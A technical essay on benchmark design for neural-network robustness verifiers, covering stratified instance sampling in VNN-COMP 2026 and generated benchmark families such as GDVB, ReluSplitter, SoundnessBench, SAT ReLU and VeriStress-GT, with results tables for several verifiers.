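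The two existing results differ in both instances and tuning, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. Of the two missing experiments, the easier would be to run the verifiers with default settings on the competition instances. If β-CROWN still dominated, tuning could not explain its lead in the competition.

An analyst could test the effect of size without new runs, because König and colleagues published their data. The analyst could repeatedly draw 17 of the 79 networks at random and count how often a single GPU verifier solves every instance the others solve. If this happened often, a small benchmark could make one verifier look dominant by chance. The analyst should draw whole networks rather than individual instances, because errors often affect every image of a network.

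### Later evidence on complementarity

Newer results support the finding that the best verifier depends on the instances. Troxell and colleagues, for example, found that different verifiers performed best on MNIST_fc and oval21. The newer results give less clear evidence of how much a portfolio would gain.

Combining verifiers could help less in the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe. α,β-CROWN failed to solve only 6% of the regular instances, so adding all the other verifiers could raise the solve rate by at most 6 percentage points, whereas adding the other two GPU verifiers to β-CROWN raised the solve rate by 12 points on the study's ReLU networks. Tuning may again account for part of the difference.

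A small gain on today's benchmarks could also mean that the benchmarks contain too few of the instances on which verifiers differ. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), which tests α,β-CROWN on seven networks with several time limits, argues that developers have mainly optimised verifiers for easy instances. Its example is a network that researchers had trained to be easy to verify, which left it with very low accuracy. If developers and benchmark designers both favour such networks, collecting more of them from public repositories will add few instances that need a long search. A designer who wants those instances has to measure running times and select the instances that take longest.

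## Sampling instances by measured running time

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organisers, chose the instances of Challenging Certified Training, a family in VNN-COMP 2026, by their measured running times. This is stratified sampling, in which the designer divides a population into groups by hardness and draws a fixed number of instances from each. It guarantees that hard instances appear, but makes them much more common in the family than among the images they came from.

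### Four groups from 60,000 runs

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training that minimises

w · L_ver + (1 − w) · L_adv

Here L_ver is the network's loss according to interval bounds, L_adv is its loss on adversarial examples, and w sets the balance between them.

According to Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. From each network's results, Kaulen took ten instances:

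| Running time of α,β-CROWN | Instances per network | Instances in the family | Share of the family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 s | 2 | 12 | 20% |
| 10–100 s | 2 | 12 | 20% |
| 100–1,000 s | 3 | 18 | 30% |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 | 30% |

A random sample of 60 images would have contained about three timeouts, compared with 18 here.

In these measurements, the timeouts alone took 832 hours of running time, while a verifier needs at most six hours to attempt the finished family. A designer with less computing power could run the verifier on 1,000 random images per network. Even the network with the fewest timeouts would then have about 13, more than enough to draw three. The estimated group sizes would be less exact, but a share of 6.6% would still have a standard error of only 0.8 percentage points.

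### What each sampled timeout stands for

Timeouts make up 30% of the family but only 4.99% of the 60,000 instances. This distortion varies a lot between networks. The third column below shows each network's number of timeouts divided by three, the number Kaulen sampled.

| Network | Timeouts among 10,000 images | Images per sampled timeout | Over-representation of timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
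| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 658 (6.58%) | 219 | 4.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 1,433 (14.33%) | 478 | 2.1 times |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 134 (1.34%) | 45 | 22 times |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 132 (1.32%) | 44 | 23 times |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 236 (2.36%) | 79 | 13 times |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 401 (4.01%) | 134 | 7.5 times |

Each of the 18 sampled timeouts is worth the same number of points, but a timeout from the wide 2/255 network represents 11 times as many images as one from the wide 8/255 network.

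Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report results that help explain why the 2/255 networks time out more often. They retrained two CIFAR-10 networks with published MTL-IBP settings. At 2/255, CROWN's bounds proved 50.1% of the images robust and an attack failed on 68.8%, which left 18.7% for slower methods to settle. At 8/255, only 5.7% remained.

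### The missing group sizes

Estimating the solve rate across all 60,000 instances requires weighting each group's results by the group's size. The competition report gives the number of timeouts but not the sizes of the other three groups, so an analyst can't make this estimate from it.

The published accuracies give the answers for these images but not the running times. On the standard 2/255 network, the 9,342 images without a timeout consist of 6,604 that are provably robust, 1,646 that the network misclassifies, and 1,092 that it classifies correctly but that have a counterexample. The misclassified images are almost certainly in the fastest group, but the others could be in any of the three groups.

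The related study by Kaulen and colleagues allows a rough estimate for similar networks. They verified ten MTL-IBP networks of the same standard architecture at 2/255, again with α,β-CROWN and 10,000 images each. The runs took 1,311 hours (47.2 seconds per image) with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 208 hours (7.5 seconds per image) with a limit of 100 seconds. The difference of 39.7 seconds is the average time an image spent running after the first 100 seconds. Dividing it by the 900 seconds between the limits shows that, on average over that interval, 4.4% of the images were still running.

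At least 4.4% of the images must therefore have still been running after 100 seconds. The share can't be above 7.5%, because each of these images alone uses at least 100 seconds. In the family as a whole, 60% of the instances took longer than 100 seconds.

These bounds can't replace the family's missing sizes, because the ten networks were easier to verify. At most 4.4% of their images timed out, compared with 6.58% for the family's standard 2/255 network. But the calculation needs only two totals, which a designer could publish even if they can't publish every running time.

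In the same study, cutting the time limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 hardly changed which training settings gave the best combinations of accuracy and provable robustness. Researchers choosing a training method could therefore often do without long runs. They still need long runs to report the highest share of images they can prove robust, and Kaulen built the family to address that bottleneck.

### The time limit and the results

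At 1,000 seconds each, 60 instances would take 16.7 hours, which exceeds the competition's six-hour cap, so the actual limits average 360 seconds. The limits must vary, because NeuralSAT took 531 seconds to solve one instance. For example, limits of 100 seconds for the 24 instances in the two fastest groups would leave 533 seconds for each of the other 36.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved of 60 | Score |
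| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 (63%) | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 (55%) | 86.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 (33%) | 52.6 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 (27%) | 42.1 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 (18%) | 28.9 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 (7%) | 10.5 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 (5%) | 7.9 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(n2v is a Python successor to NNV, and Agate is an early-stage tool that had three answers counted as wrong.)

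The verifiers' results on this family differ widely, but the evidence for the order of the top two is weak. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck differed on seven instances, of which α,β-CROWN solved six and Vibecheck solved one. If each instance had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

Ladner and colleagues also list the outcome of every instance. The list doesn't name the groups, but it seems to give the ten instances from each network in order, from the fastest group to the timeouts. On that reading, the top two did as follows:

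| Group in Kaulen's runs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 s | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 10–100 s | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 100–1,000 s | 12 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Timeout | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Suppose, for illustration, that the four groups made up 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the images for every network. The weighted solve rates would be 93.9% for α,β-CROWN and 85.7% for Vibecheck, compared with raw rates of 63% and 55%. Almost all of the 8-point gap between the weighted rates comes from one instance in the fastest group, where Vibecheck missed a counterexample that SuperSimple found in less than three seconds. If Vibecheck had found it, its weighted rate would have been 92.8%.

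Even with known group sizes, this family would be a poor basis for estimating population solve rates, because it has only 12 instances from what is probably by far the largest group. A designer who also wants a precise population estimate would have to add many fast instances. These take little time to run, but under the competition's rules their time limits would still count towards the six hours.

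The mixed time limits cause a smaller problem. A weighted solve rate normally estimates the share of instances a verifier would solve within a single time limit, such as six minutes per instance. When the limits differ between instances, the estimate doesn't correspond to any single limit.

### When one verifier defines hardness

Kaulen's groups reflect how hard the instances are for α,β-CROWN. It is the only entrant that was certain to face instances it had already failed to solve, and those instances make up 30% of the family.

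An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose verifiers A and D each time out on 5% of images, so they are equally good on the population, and half of A's timeouts are also timeouts for D. A designer uses A's running times to build a family of 60 instances, including 18 on which A timed out. If A repeats its earlier results, it solves 42 instances. D solves about nine of the 18 and, assuming its remaining failures are spread evenly over the images that A solves, about 41 of the other 42. With a total of about 50, D looks clearly better than A.

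Weighting removes this bias. D solves 97.4% of the images that A solves and 50% of those that A doesn't, so its weighted rate is 0.95 × 97.4% + 0.05 × 50% = 95%, the same as A's. This works whichever verifier defines the groups, as long as the group sizes are known. Publishing the missing sizes would therefore let analysts correct for the use of a single reference verifier.

The shorter limits in the competition put α,β-CROWN at a further disadvantage. An instance that it took 700 seconds to solve in Kaulen's runs would probably time out with a limit of 360 or 530 seconds. This may explain why it failed to solve six instances in the group from 100 to 1,000 seconds. No other verifier solved those six either.

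Despite these handicaps, α,β-CROWN came first, and it failed on only one instance in the family that another verifier solved. This is consistent with today's verifiers mostly failing on the same images in this population, in which case the choice of reference would matter less than in the invented example. The evidence is weak, though, because the other verifiers also had shorter time limits than α,β-CROWN had in Kaulen's runs.

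#### One run is a noisy measure

If the list of instances follows the groups, some instances were easier than their group suggests. Vibecheck found counterexamples for three of the 18 timeouts. α,β-CROWN itself found two of these, in 12 and 29 seconds, and SuperSimple found the same two in 31 and 10 seconds. Kaulen's runs presumably missed them, either by chance or because of the search settings, and then used the rest of the 1,000 seconds on other methods.

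Some proved instances also changed groups. NeuralSAT proved three instances from the 100-to-1,000-second group in about 14 seconds each. In the competition, α,β-CROWN took roughly 70 seconds on each and Vibecheck took about 240.

Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration, while VNN-COMP allowed teams to tune their tools. The competition's call for participation set deadlines of 8 May for new families and 30 June for the final versions of the verifiers' scripts, so teams had more than seven weeks to adjust their tools to a family submitted on time. The hardware may also have differed, since Kaulen and colleagues used H100 GPUs in a related study, and these are considerably faster than the A10G that α,β-CROWN used in the competition.

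A designer can reduce the noise by repeating the reference run on the selected instances with a new random seed, which takes very little compute compared with 60,000 runs. An instance that times out once and then takes 12 seconds isn't reliably hard. The designer should record both times but leave the instance in its original group, because moving it would invalidate the weights.

### Other ways to form the groups

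Using several reference verifiers is the most direct remedy, but the result depends on how the designer combines their times. The designer could use the fastest time, so that an instance counts as a timeout only if every reference verifier fails. This treats the references alike, but it hides the instances on which they differ. In the example with A and D, only A fails on 2.5% of the images, only D fails on another 2.5%, and both fail on a further 2.5%. Using the fastest time groups the first two sets with the images that both verifiers solve, as part of the 97.5% that at least one solves.

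Grouping by who succeeds avoids this:

| Group | Share of the population | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both A and D solve it | 92.5% | Estimating the population solve rate |
| Only A solves it | 2.5% | Measuring complementarity |
| Only D solves it | 2.5% | Measuring complementarity |
| Neither solves it | 2.5% | Measuring future progress |

If the designer draws equally from the two middle groups, the raw totals no longer favour either verifier. They may still favour a third verifier that wasn't a reference, since the selection didn't take its failures into account. Adding it as a reference would raise the number of groups from four to eight, and some of these may be nearly empty. For a competition with 13 entrants, the designer would have to choose a few dissimilar verifiers as references, as CRIL does for its solvers.

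Running a second verifier on all 60,000 images could easily take hundreds more hours. Running two verifiers on 1,000 random images per network would take 12,000 runs in total, a fifth of the number Kaulen used.

A designer can group images by features, such as the number of unstable neurons, without running complete verification. The weights are correct even if the features predict hardness badly, because the designer can count exactly how many images fall into each group. But badly chosen features don't concentrate the hard instances in one group. At a timeout rate of 4.99%, a designer would need about 360 random images to get 18 timeouts. If a feature could pick out a fifth of the images, and that fifth contained four fifths of the timeouts, about 90 images from it would be enough.

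That suggests using features and running times in sequence. The designer first groups all the images by a feature that is quick to compute, then runs two or three verifiers on a random sample from each group, taking more images from the group that looks hard. Finally, the designer samples the benchmark from those images according to their measured running times. Each image's overall chance of selection is the product of its chances at the two sampling steps, so an analyst can still weight the results if the designer publishes both chances.

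## Generating instances to fill gaps and fix the correct answer

A designer can sample only from existing instances, and some networks yield very few of medium hardness. The designer can instead generate instances and adjust them until they are as hard as needed. Some methods also fix the correct answer in advance, so the designer can check a verifier's answers without running another verifier.

| Method | Starting point | Result | Correct answer |
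| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDVB | A trained network and a property | Retrained networks of other sizes and shapes, with the property scaled or moved | Unknown |
| ReluSplitter | An existing instance | The same function with more unstable neurons | Same as the original's |
| SoundnessBench | Random inputs and labels | Small networks with hidden counterexamples | Sat |
| SAT ReLU | A logic formula | A network that encodes the formula | Follows from the formula |
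| VeriStress-GT | A recipe with a proof | A network that is robust by construction | Unsat |

### GDVB: many designs from one network

In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) aimed to vary every factor known to affect verifiers. To find these factors, they changed one aspect of an MNIST instance at a time and checked whether any verifier's running time or success rate changed. All nine candidates had an effect: the number of neurons, the number and type of layers, the activation function, the number and range of input values, the radius, the input at the centre of the box, and the trained weights.

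Many factors affected only some verifiers. A larger radius slowed ReLuplex but not Neurify, and the number of input values affected BaB's success rate but not ReLuplex's. A designer who tests factors on a single verifier could therefore miss some. The study looked for any example of an effect, so it doesn't rank the factors by importance.

#### Covering arrays

Trying every combination of factors would take far too many instances. GDVB uses a covering array, which is a table with one row per instance and one column per factor. In an array of strength 2, every pair of levels from any two columns appears together in at least one row. Xu and colleagues give an example based on DAVE-2, a network with 82,668 neurons that estimates a steering angle from a camera image. With three factors at two levels each, there are eight combinations, but four instances cover all the pairs:

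| Instance | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The smaller set of instances can miss some failures. For example, a verifier that fails only when a network has all its neurons, all its convolutional layers and half its fully connected layers would pass all four tests. The smaller set also makes failures harder to explain. The two instances with all the neurons are also the two with the same percentage of both types of layer, so if a verifier fails on both, an analyst can't tell which property is responsible.

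The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. GDVB's standard version has seven factors with five or six levels each, or 112,500 combinations before it excludes impossible ones, such as a network with no layers. GDVB covered the pairs with 44 instances for DAVE-2 and 30 for a large MNIST network with about 48,000 neurons.

GDVB builds each network by removing or shrinking layers of the original, then training the result to reproduce the original's outputs, a method called distillation. Xu and colleagues trained every network five times with different starting weights. Training took 24 hours of computing for the MNIST set and 158 hours for DAVE-2.

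#### What the generated sets revealed about rankings

The table gives the average number of instances each verifier solved over the five trainings, with a limit of four hours per instance. ERAN appears four times because Xu and colleagues tested four of its bounding methods.

| Verifier | MNIST set, solved of 30 | DAVE-2 set, solved of 44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| ERAN, DeepPoly | 21.0 | 18.4 |
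| ERAN, RefinePoly | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| ERAN, DeepZono | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| ERAN, RefineZono | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| ReLuplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| BaB | 0.2 | 0 |
| BaBSB | 0 | 0 |

The order is the same for both sets except that Planet and ReLuplex change places. On DAVE-2 they are one instance apart, about as much as either score varied between trainings. The results for each factor explain more than the totals. ReLuplex coped well with several fully connected layers but struggled with convolutional layers and large networks. RefineZono and RefinePoly, later and more elaborate versions of DeepZono and DeepPoly, did worse than their predecessors on networks with more layers, which a benchmark of shallow networks might not have shown.

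Xu and colleagues argue that GDVB's instances represent real use because each is derived from a network that someone uses. This is only partly convincing, because although the task and the training data are real, nobody would steer a car with a version of DAVE-2 that has a fifth of its neurons. The covering array also determines how often each design appears, so the share of instances solved is an average over an artificial grid. And since GDVB retrains each network, the correct answers for the new networks are unknown, even if the answer for the original was known.

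Varied designs don't guarantee hard instances either, so later users added a filter. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) combined 38 generated MNIST networks with 16 properties, ran α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB for up to 200 seconds on each of the 608 instances, and kept 90 hard ones. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, used a similar set of 60 CIFAR-10 instances. If such a filter keeps the instances on which particular verifiers are slow, it puts those verifiers at the same disadvantage as the reference verifier in Kaulen's sampling.

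### ReluSplitter: the same function with more unstable neurons

Retraining is unnecessary if the goal is only to make an instance harder. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites part of a network without changing what it computes. It replaces a stable neuron, which a verifier can treat exactly, with a group that contains two unstable ones.

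Let z be the value that the neuron receives, with l < z < u. ReluSplitter picks a threshold τ between l and u, a positive number s and a negative number t. It then builds two neurons and a third that merges them:

a = ReLU(s · (z − τ))

b = ReLU(t · (z − τ))

m = ReLU(a/s + b/t + τ)

If z is at least τ, then b is zero and a/s equals z − τ. If z is below τ, then a is zero and b/t equals z − τ. In both cases m = ReLU(z), so the merged neuron always gives the original output. But z − τ can be positive or negative, so both a and b are unstable.

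In Li and Nguyen's worked example, z lies between 3 and 7, and they choose τ = 4.5, s = 1 and t = −1. The input to a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and the input to b ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. The network goes from two unstable neurons to four, so the number of on-off combinations rises from 4 to 16.

The split weakens linear bounds but not interval bounds. At z = 4.5, both new neurons output zero, but their upper lines allow each to output up to 2.5 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.94, so linear bounds place the merged output between 3.56 and 5.44. Interval bounds still give 3 to 7. Therefore, of the five numbers in the Difficulty Profile, only the fraction of unstable neurons can change. The other four, including the one that measures the looseness of interval bounds, stay the same.

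For a convolutional layer, ReluSplitter has to split a whole filter, which many neurons share. No single τ is likely to destabilise all of them, so the program searches for the value that destabilises the most neurons.

#### How much slower the verifiers became

Li and Nguyen took instances that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and split neurons in the first ReLU layer to add instability. Splitting also makes a network larger, so as a control they built a second version of each instance with the same number of extra neurons but no added instability. The table shows how much longer the unstable version took than the control, as a multiple of the original running time. A value of 1 means that instability added as much time as the original instance took.

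| Family | Instances | Verifier | Median | Mean | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 156 | α,β-CROWN | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| | | Marabou | 0.32 | 1.59 | 55 |
| | | NeuralSAT | 0.09 | 0.72 | 5.6 |
| | | nnenum | 0.04 | 0.31 | 3.7 |
| MNIST_fc | 41 | α,β-CROWN | 0.02 | 11.54 | 149 |
| | | Marabou | 0.73 | 5.82 | 19 |
| | | NeuralSAT | 0.25 | 5.28 | 65 |
| | | nnenum | 3.01 | 5.91 | 53 |
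| oval21 | 86 | α,β-CROWN | 0.79 | 1.86 | 25 |
| | | NeuralSAT | 1.49 | 8.72 | 44 |
| SRI ResNet | 67 | α,β-CROWN | 0.00 | 3.17 | 185 |
| | | NeuralSAT | 0.68 | 3.87 | 78 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few instances slow down a lot while many barely change. Li and Nguyen explain that fixed costs, such as loading the software, dominate the running time of the easiest instances. The largest values may be too low, since a run that times out has no final time.

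A split instance may not be of medium hardness. On oval21 and SRI ResNet, 55 split instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran them with a 20-minute limit, and only seven were solved. To fill the middle range, a designer would have to split fewer neurons or try several thresholds, and measure the running time after each change.

Splitting revealed differences between the verifiers. All four could solve the 41 original MNIST_fc instances. After splitting, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, while nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. (Nguyen also works on NeuralSAT.) The experiment also revealed some odd behaviour. Some split instances crashed nnenum, and α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the larger control networks even though it quickly solved both the original and the unstable version.

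#### Could a verifier undo the split?

A verifier could easily detect the split, at least in its published form. The weights and bias of b are those of a multiplied by a negative number, c = t/s. A program can find such pairs by scaling every neuron's weights to the same length and looking for exact opposites. If the next layer multiplies a by p and b by q, the pair contributes p · s · (z − τ) when z is above τ and q · t · (z − τ) when z is below it. These are the same linear function if p = q · c, which holds for the split because p = 1/s and q = 1/t. The program can then replace both neurons with the original one.

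Random values of s and t don't prevent this, because they change the length of the weights but not their direction. Rounding might require a small tolerance. Li and Nguyen do not test whether a verifier could learn the pattern. Developers have an incentive to try, though, since Ladner and colleagues list a ReluSplitter family in the 2026 competition. A tool that only reversed the split would score better without being faster on ordinary networks.

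A more general improvement to a verifier, such as detecting that two neurons depend on the same quantity and are never both on, would be valuable because related neurons may also occur in trained networks. To distinguish such an improvement from a trick, a designer could vary the rewriting rule, keep some rules private until the final run, and test the verifier on trained networks with no splits.

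### Why known answers matter

ReluSplitter provides a simple test of a verifier's correctness. The original and split instances have the same answer, so a verifier that answers sat on one and unsat on the other must be wrong on one of them. Li and Nguyen found no such contradictions. But a verifier that gives the same wrong answer on both would pass, so the test can't replace knowing the correct answer.

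*DeepGalaxy* (2022), an early paper on testing verifiers, named the lack of an oracle (an independent source of correct answers) as a main difficulty. The competition still has this problem because it accepts an unsat answer unless somebody finds a counterexample. Agreement between verifiers is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, since they may share code.

A benchmark set needs both known sat and known unsat instances because they serve different purposes. A designer who knows that a counterexample exists can mark any unsat answer wrong, so verifiers gain nothing by guessing unsat. On an instance known to have no counterexample, a timeout means that the verifier missed a proof. If the correct answer is unknown, one can't tell whether an unsolved instance was robust.

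### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that attacks miss

A sat instance catches a wrong proof only if the verifier doesn't find the counterexample first. *SoundnessBench* therefore describes how to train networks with counterexamples that attacks usually miss. For each chosen input, its developers pick a random point close to a corner of the box and train the network with two goals:

- At the chosen point, a wrong class should have the highest score, but only just. The training target for its lead is 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.
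- Everywhere else in the box that an attack looks, the network should give the correct class. Training uses the 300 most recent attacks on each input, since training only on the latest one tended to undo earlier progress.

After training, they removed every planted counterexample that a much stronger attack could find. The 260 attempts left 206 counterexamples, spread over 26 small networks of nine designs. In two of these networks, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was less than 0.001, although the boxes extend 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. Each network also has ten ordinary inputs without planted counterexamples, so a verifier can't succeed by answering sat on every instance.

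The benchmark exposed wrong proofs by three established verifiers:

| Network type | Verifiers with wrong proofs | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pooling | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | From 3 to 9 of the 9 instances on one network, depending on the tool and its settings, and the only instance on another |
| Tanh | Marabou (2023 version) | All 10 instances on one network |
| Vision transformer | Marabou (2023 version) | 19 of 20 instances on two networks |

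α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. When a network broke this assumption, the library gave invalid bounds without a warning. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, because they agreed. The developers of auto_LiRPA have fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspected the connection to an external solver.

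The networks are unlike any that people would deploy, since their inputs are 10 to 75 random numbers and their labels are also random. The counterexamples may also become easier to find over time. Each planted counterexample changes every input value by at least 98% of ε, so a developer who knows this can concentrate the search near the corners of the allowed input region. With ten input values, there are only 1,024 corners to try. A benchmark designer can respond by training new networks with counterexamples elsewhere and keeping their locations secret.

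### SAT ReLU: turning a formula into a network

Logic formulas are another source of known answers. SAT ReLU, a family in the 2026 competition, encodes such formulas as networks. The following construction illustrates the idea, though SAT ReLU may encode them differently.

Give each variable of the formula an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. A clause such as "a or not b or c" fails only if a and c are false and b is true. One neuron can detect this:

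ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

Its output is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A verifier could cheat by setting every input to 0.5, so the network also adds a penalty for each input equal to its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. For a, this is a − ReLU(2a − 1). The margin is then

μ = (sum of clause outputs) + (sum of penalties) − 1/2

If some assignment satisfies the formula, μ = −1/2 at that assignment, so the instance is sat. If none does, at least one clause fails when each input is rounded to 0 or 1. Moving the inputs back to their original values can lower that clause's output by at most the total distance moved, and the penalties add that distance back. The two sums therefore total at least 1, so μ is at least 1/2 everywhere in the box.

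The correct answer is thus as reliable as the answer for the formula, which a SAT solver can support with a satisfying assignment or a checkable proof. The gap between −1/2 and 1/2 also keeps small rounding errors from changing the answer. A designer can make an instance harder by choosing a harder formula, but the difficulty comes from the formula rather than from anything a network has learned. The box also covers every possible input instead of the neighbourhood of one photograph.

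### VeriStress-GT: robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues' VeriStress-GT has nine constructors for building networks that are robust by design. Each has settings that make the instance harder to verify without changing the correct answer. The two below show that when a person can prove robustness with a short argument, proving it can be either trivial or very difficult for a verifier.

#### Constant-on-box embedding

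This constructor starts with a layer that erases the input. For each input value x, it chooses two numbers, α and β, so that the interval from x0 − ε to x0 + ε lies between them. It then computes

h(x) = t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

For example, let x0 = 0.3, ε = 0.1, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and t = 2. Every allowed x is between 0.2 and 0.4, so both ReLUs output 0 and h(x) = 2. Applying h to each input coordinate maps the entire box to a single point. A network of any depth placed after this step always gives the same scores, so the designer only has to run it once to confirm that the correct class scores highest.

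Such a network is easy for interval bounds, even if it looks hard. In the example, α − x and x − β both lie between −0.3 and −0.1, so both neurons are stable. The interval for h(x) and every later interval have zero width, apart from rounding. These instances mainly test whether a verifier can detect an easy problem inside a large network and handle the network's depth.

#### Paired activations

The second constructor uses pairs of neurons that are never both off. For a list of weights w and a positive number γ, the two neurons in a pair receive

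z1 = w · (x − x0) + γ

z2 = −w · (x − x0) + γ

The sum of z1 and z2 is always 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more. The pair's output, r = max(ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2)), is therefore also at least γ. The correct class's score is the smallest output among the pairs, and every other class scores zero. If every pair uses the same γ, the margin is at least γ for every input, inside or outside the box.

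Both neurons are unstable for a verifier whenever γ < ε · Σ|w_i|. For example, with a single input and w = 1, x0 = 0, ε = 1 and γ = 0.1, each neuron receives a value between −0.9 and 1.1. The true output is |x| + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. Interval bounds treat the neurons separately and allow both to be off at once, so the lower bound is 0 and the proof fails.

Adding pairs makes the bounds looser because the network needs more ReLUs to compute the maximum and minimum, using max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q) and min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). With two pairs like the one above, the interval for each r is 0 to 2.2, so the lower bound on their minimum is −2.2, although the true minimum is still 0.1. Troxell and colleagues used up to 128 pairs with 100 input values.

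#### The other seven constructors

| Constructor | Why the network is robust | What makes it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact radius | An optimisation solver computes the critical radius, and ε is slightly smaller | ε closer to the critical radius |
| Input corners | Each rival's score is highest at a corner of the box, and the constructor checks the corners | More neurons, steeper slopes |
| Deep contractive | Each convolutional layer shrinks differences between inputs | More layers, less shrinking |
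| Paired biases | Two neurons share weights, and the one with the larger bias always gives at least as much | More pairs, larger images |
| Fixed-order attention | The output of the attention module (which weights parts of the input) can't change enough to close the margin | Longer inputs, smaller spare margin |
| Dominant-key attention | One part of the input always gets most of the weight | Weaker dominance |
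| Polynomial network | The nearest known point on the decision boundary is just outside the box | Higher degree, smaller gap |

Some of these labels are more certain than others. For polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues run a numerical search from 50 starting points to check that no other part of the boundary enters the box. The search can miss something, so these labels are not fully proved. The exact-radius labels depend on an optimisation solver that works with rounded numbers, and some of the radii are 99.99% of the computed critical radius. The solver also uses the same mixed integer method as some complete verifiers, so these labels are less independent of those verifiers than a proof on paper would be.

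#### Results for five verifiers

Each verifier had ten minutes per instance. The table shows how many instances it correctly proved robust.

| Constructor | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant on box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Paired activations | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
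| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Deep contractive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Fixed-order attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Dominant-key attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **225** | **193** | **188** | **160** | **122** | **105** |

(A separate list of totals gives 102 for nnenum.)

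As in the 79-network study, software support has a large effect on the totals. Marabou could not process 57 instances, all from the attention and polynomial constructors. The paired activations are more informative about the verification methods. PyRAT solved all 14 in an average of 21 seconds, while NeuralSAT and Marabou timed out on most. The verifiers all solved the same number of instances on the deep contractive networks, so a benchmark designer would have to make these harder or drop them.

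#### Wrong answers

All 225 instances are meant to be robust, but Marabou returned sat on five, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, particularly when ε is very close to the critical radius.

Separate instances, whose radius was slightly above the critical one so that a counterexample existed, revealed a more serious bug. A network is not robust if any rival class can overtake the correct one, and a verifier may check the rivals one at a time. One popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, had a routine that returned only the result for the last rival. Suppose class 2 can overtake the correct class but class 3 can't. If the routine checked class 2 and then class 3, it would return unsat, although the network is not robust. The corrected routine returns sat as soon as it finds a rival that can overtake the correct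 class, and unsat only when it has ruled out every rival.

This bug would not have produced a wrong answer on the 225 robust instances, for which unsat is correct.

### Do results carry over to trained networks?

One objection is that nobody uses networks like these. Their hardness may come from patterns that training never produces, and developers could spend months improving performance on problems that no user has. Such instances have zero weight in the population solve rate S(V), so including them in a benchmark's total would make it a worse guide to real use.

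SoundnessBench replies with an analogy to fuzzing, in which programmers feed a program strange, artificial inputs to expose bugs. The inputs don't need to be realistic, because a correct program should handle all of them. This is a good answer for testing correctness. A verifier is supposed to give valid proofs for the networks it receives, so one wrong proof shows that it is unsound, even if the network is artificial.

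There is also direct evidence that wrong answers on generated instances carry over to networks trained on real data. The 2023 version of Marabou gave wrong proofs on the small transformers in SoundnessBench, and it had also been unsound on the competition's vision transformers, which were trained on real photographs. The average-pooling bug could likewise affect any trained network with such a layer.

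The reply is weaker for speed and success rates. Troxell and colleagues argue that their instances help developers diagnose failures because each constructor isolates a different cause. A developer with a new way to choose which neuron to split could test it on paired activations, and one with tighter bounds could test them on input corners. This helps with real networks only if the same cause limits the verifier there.

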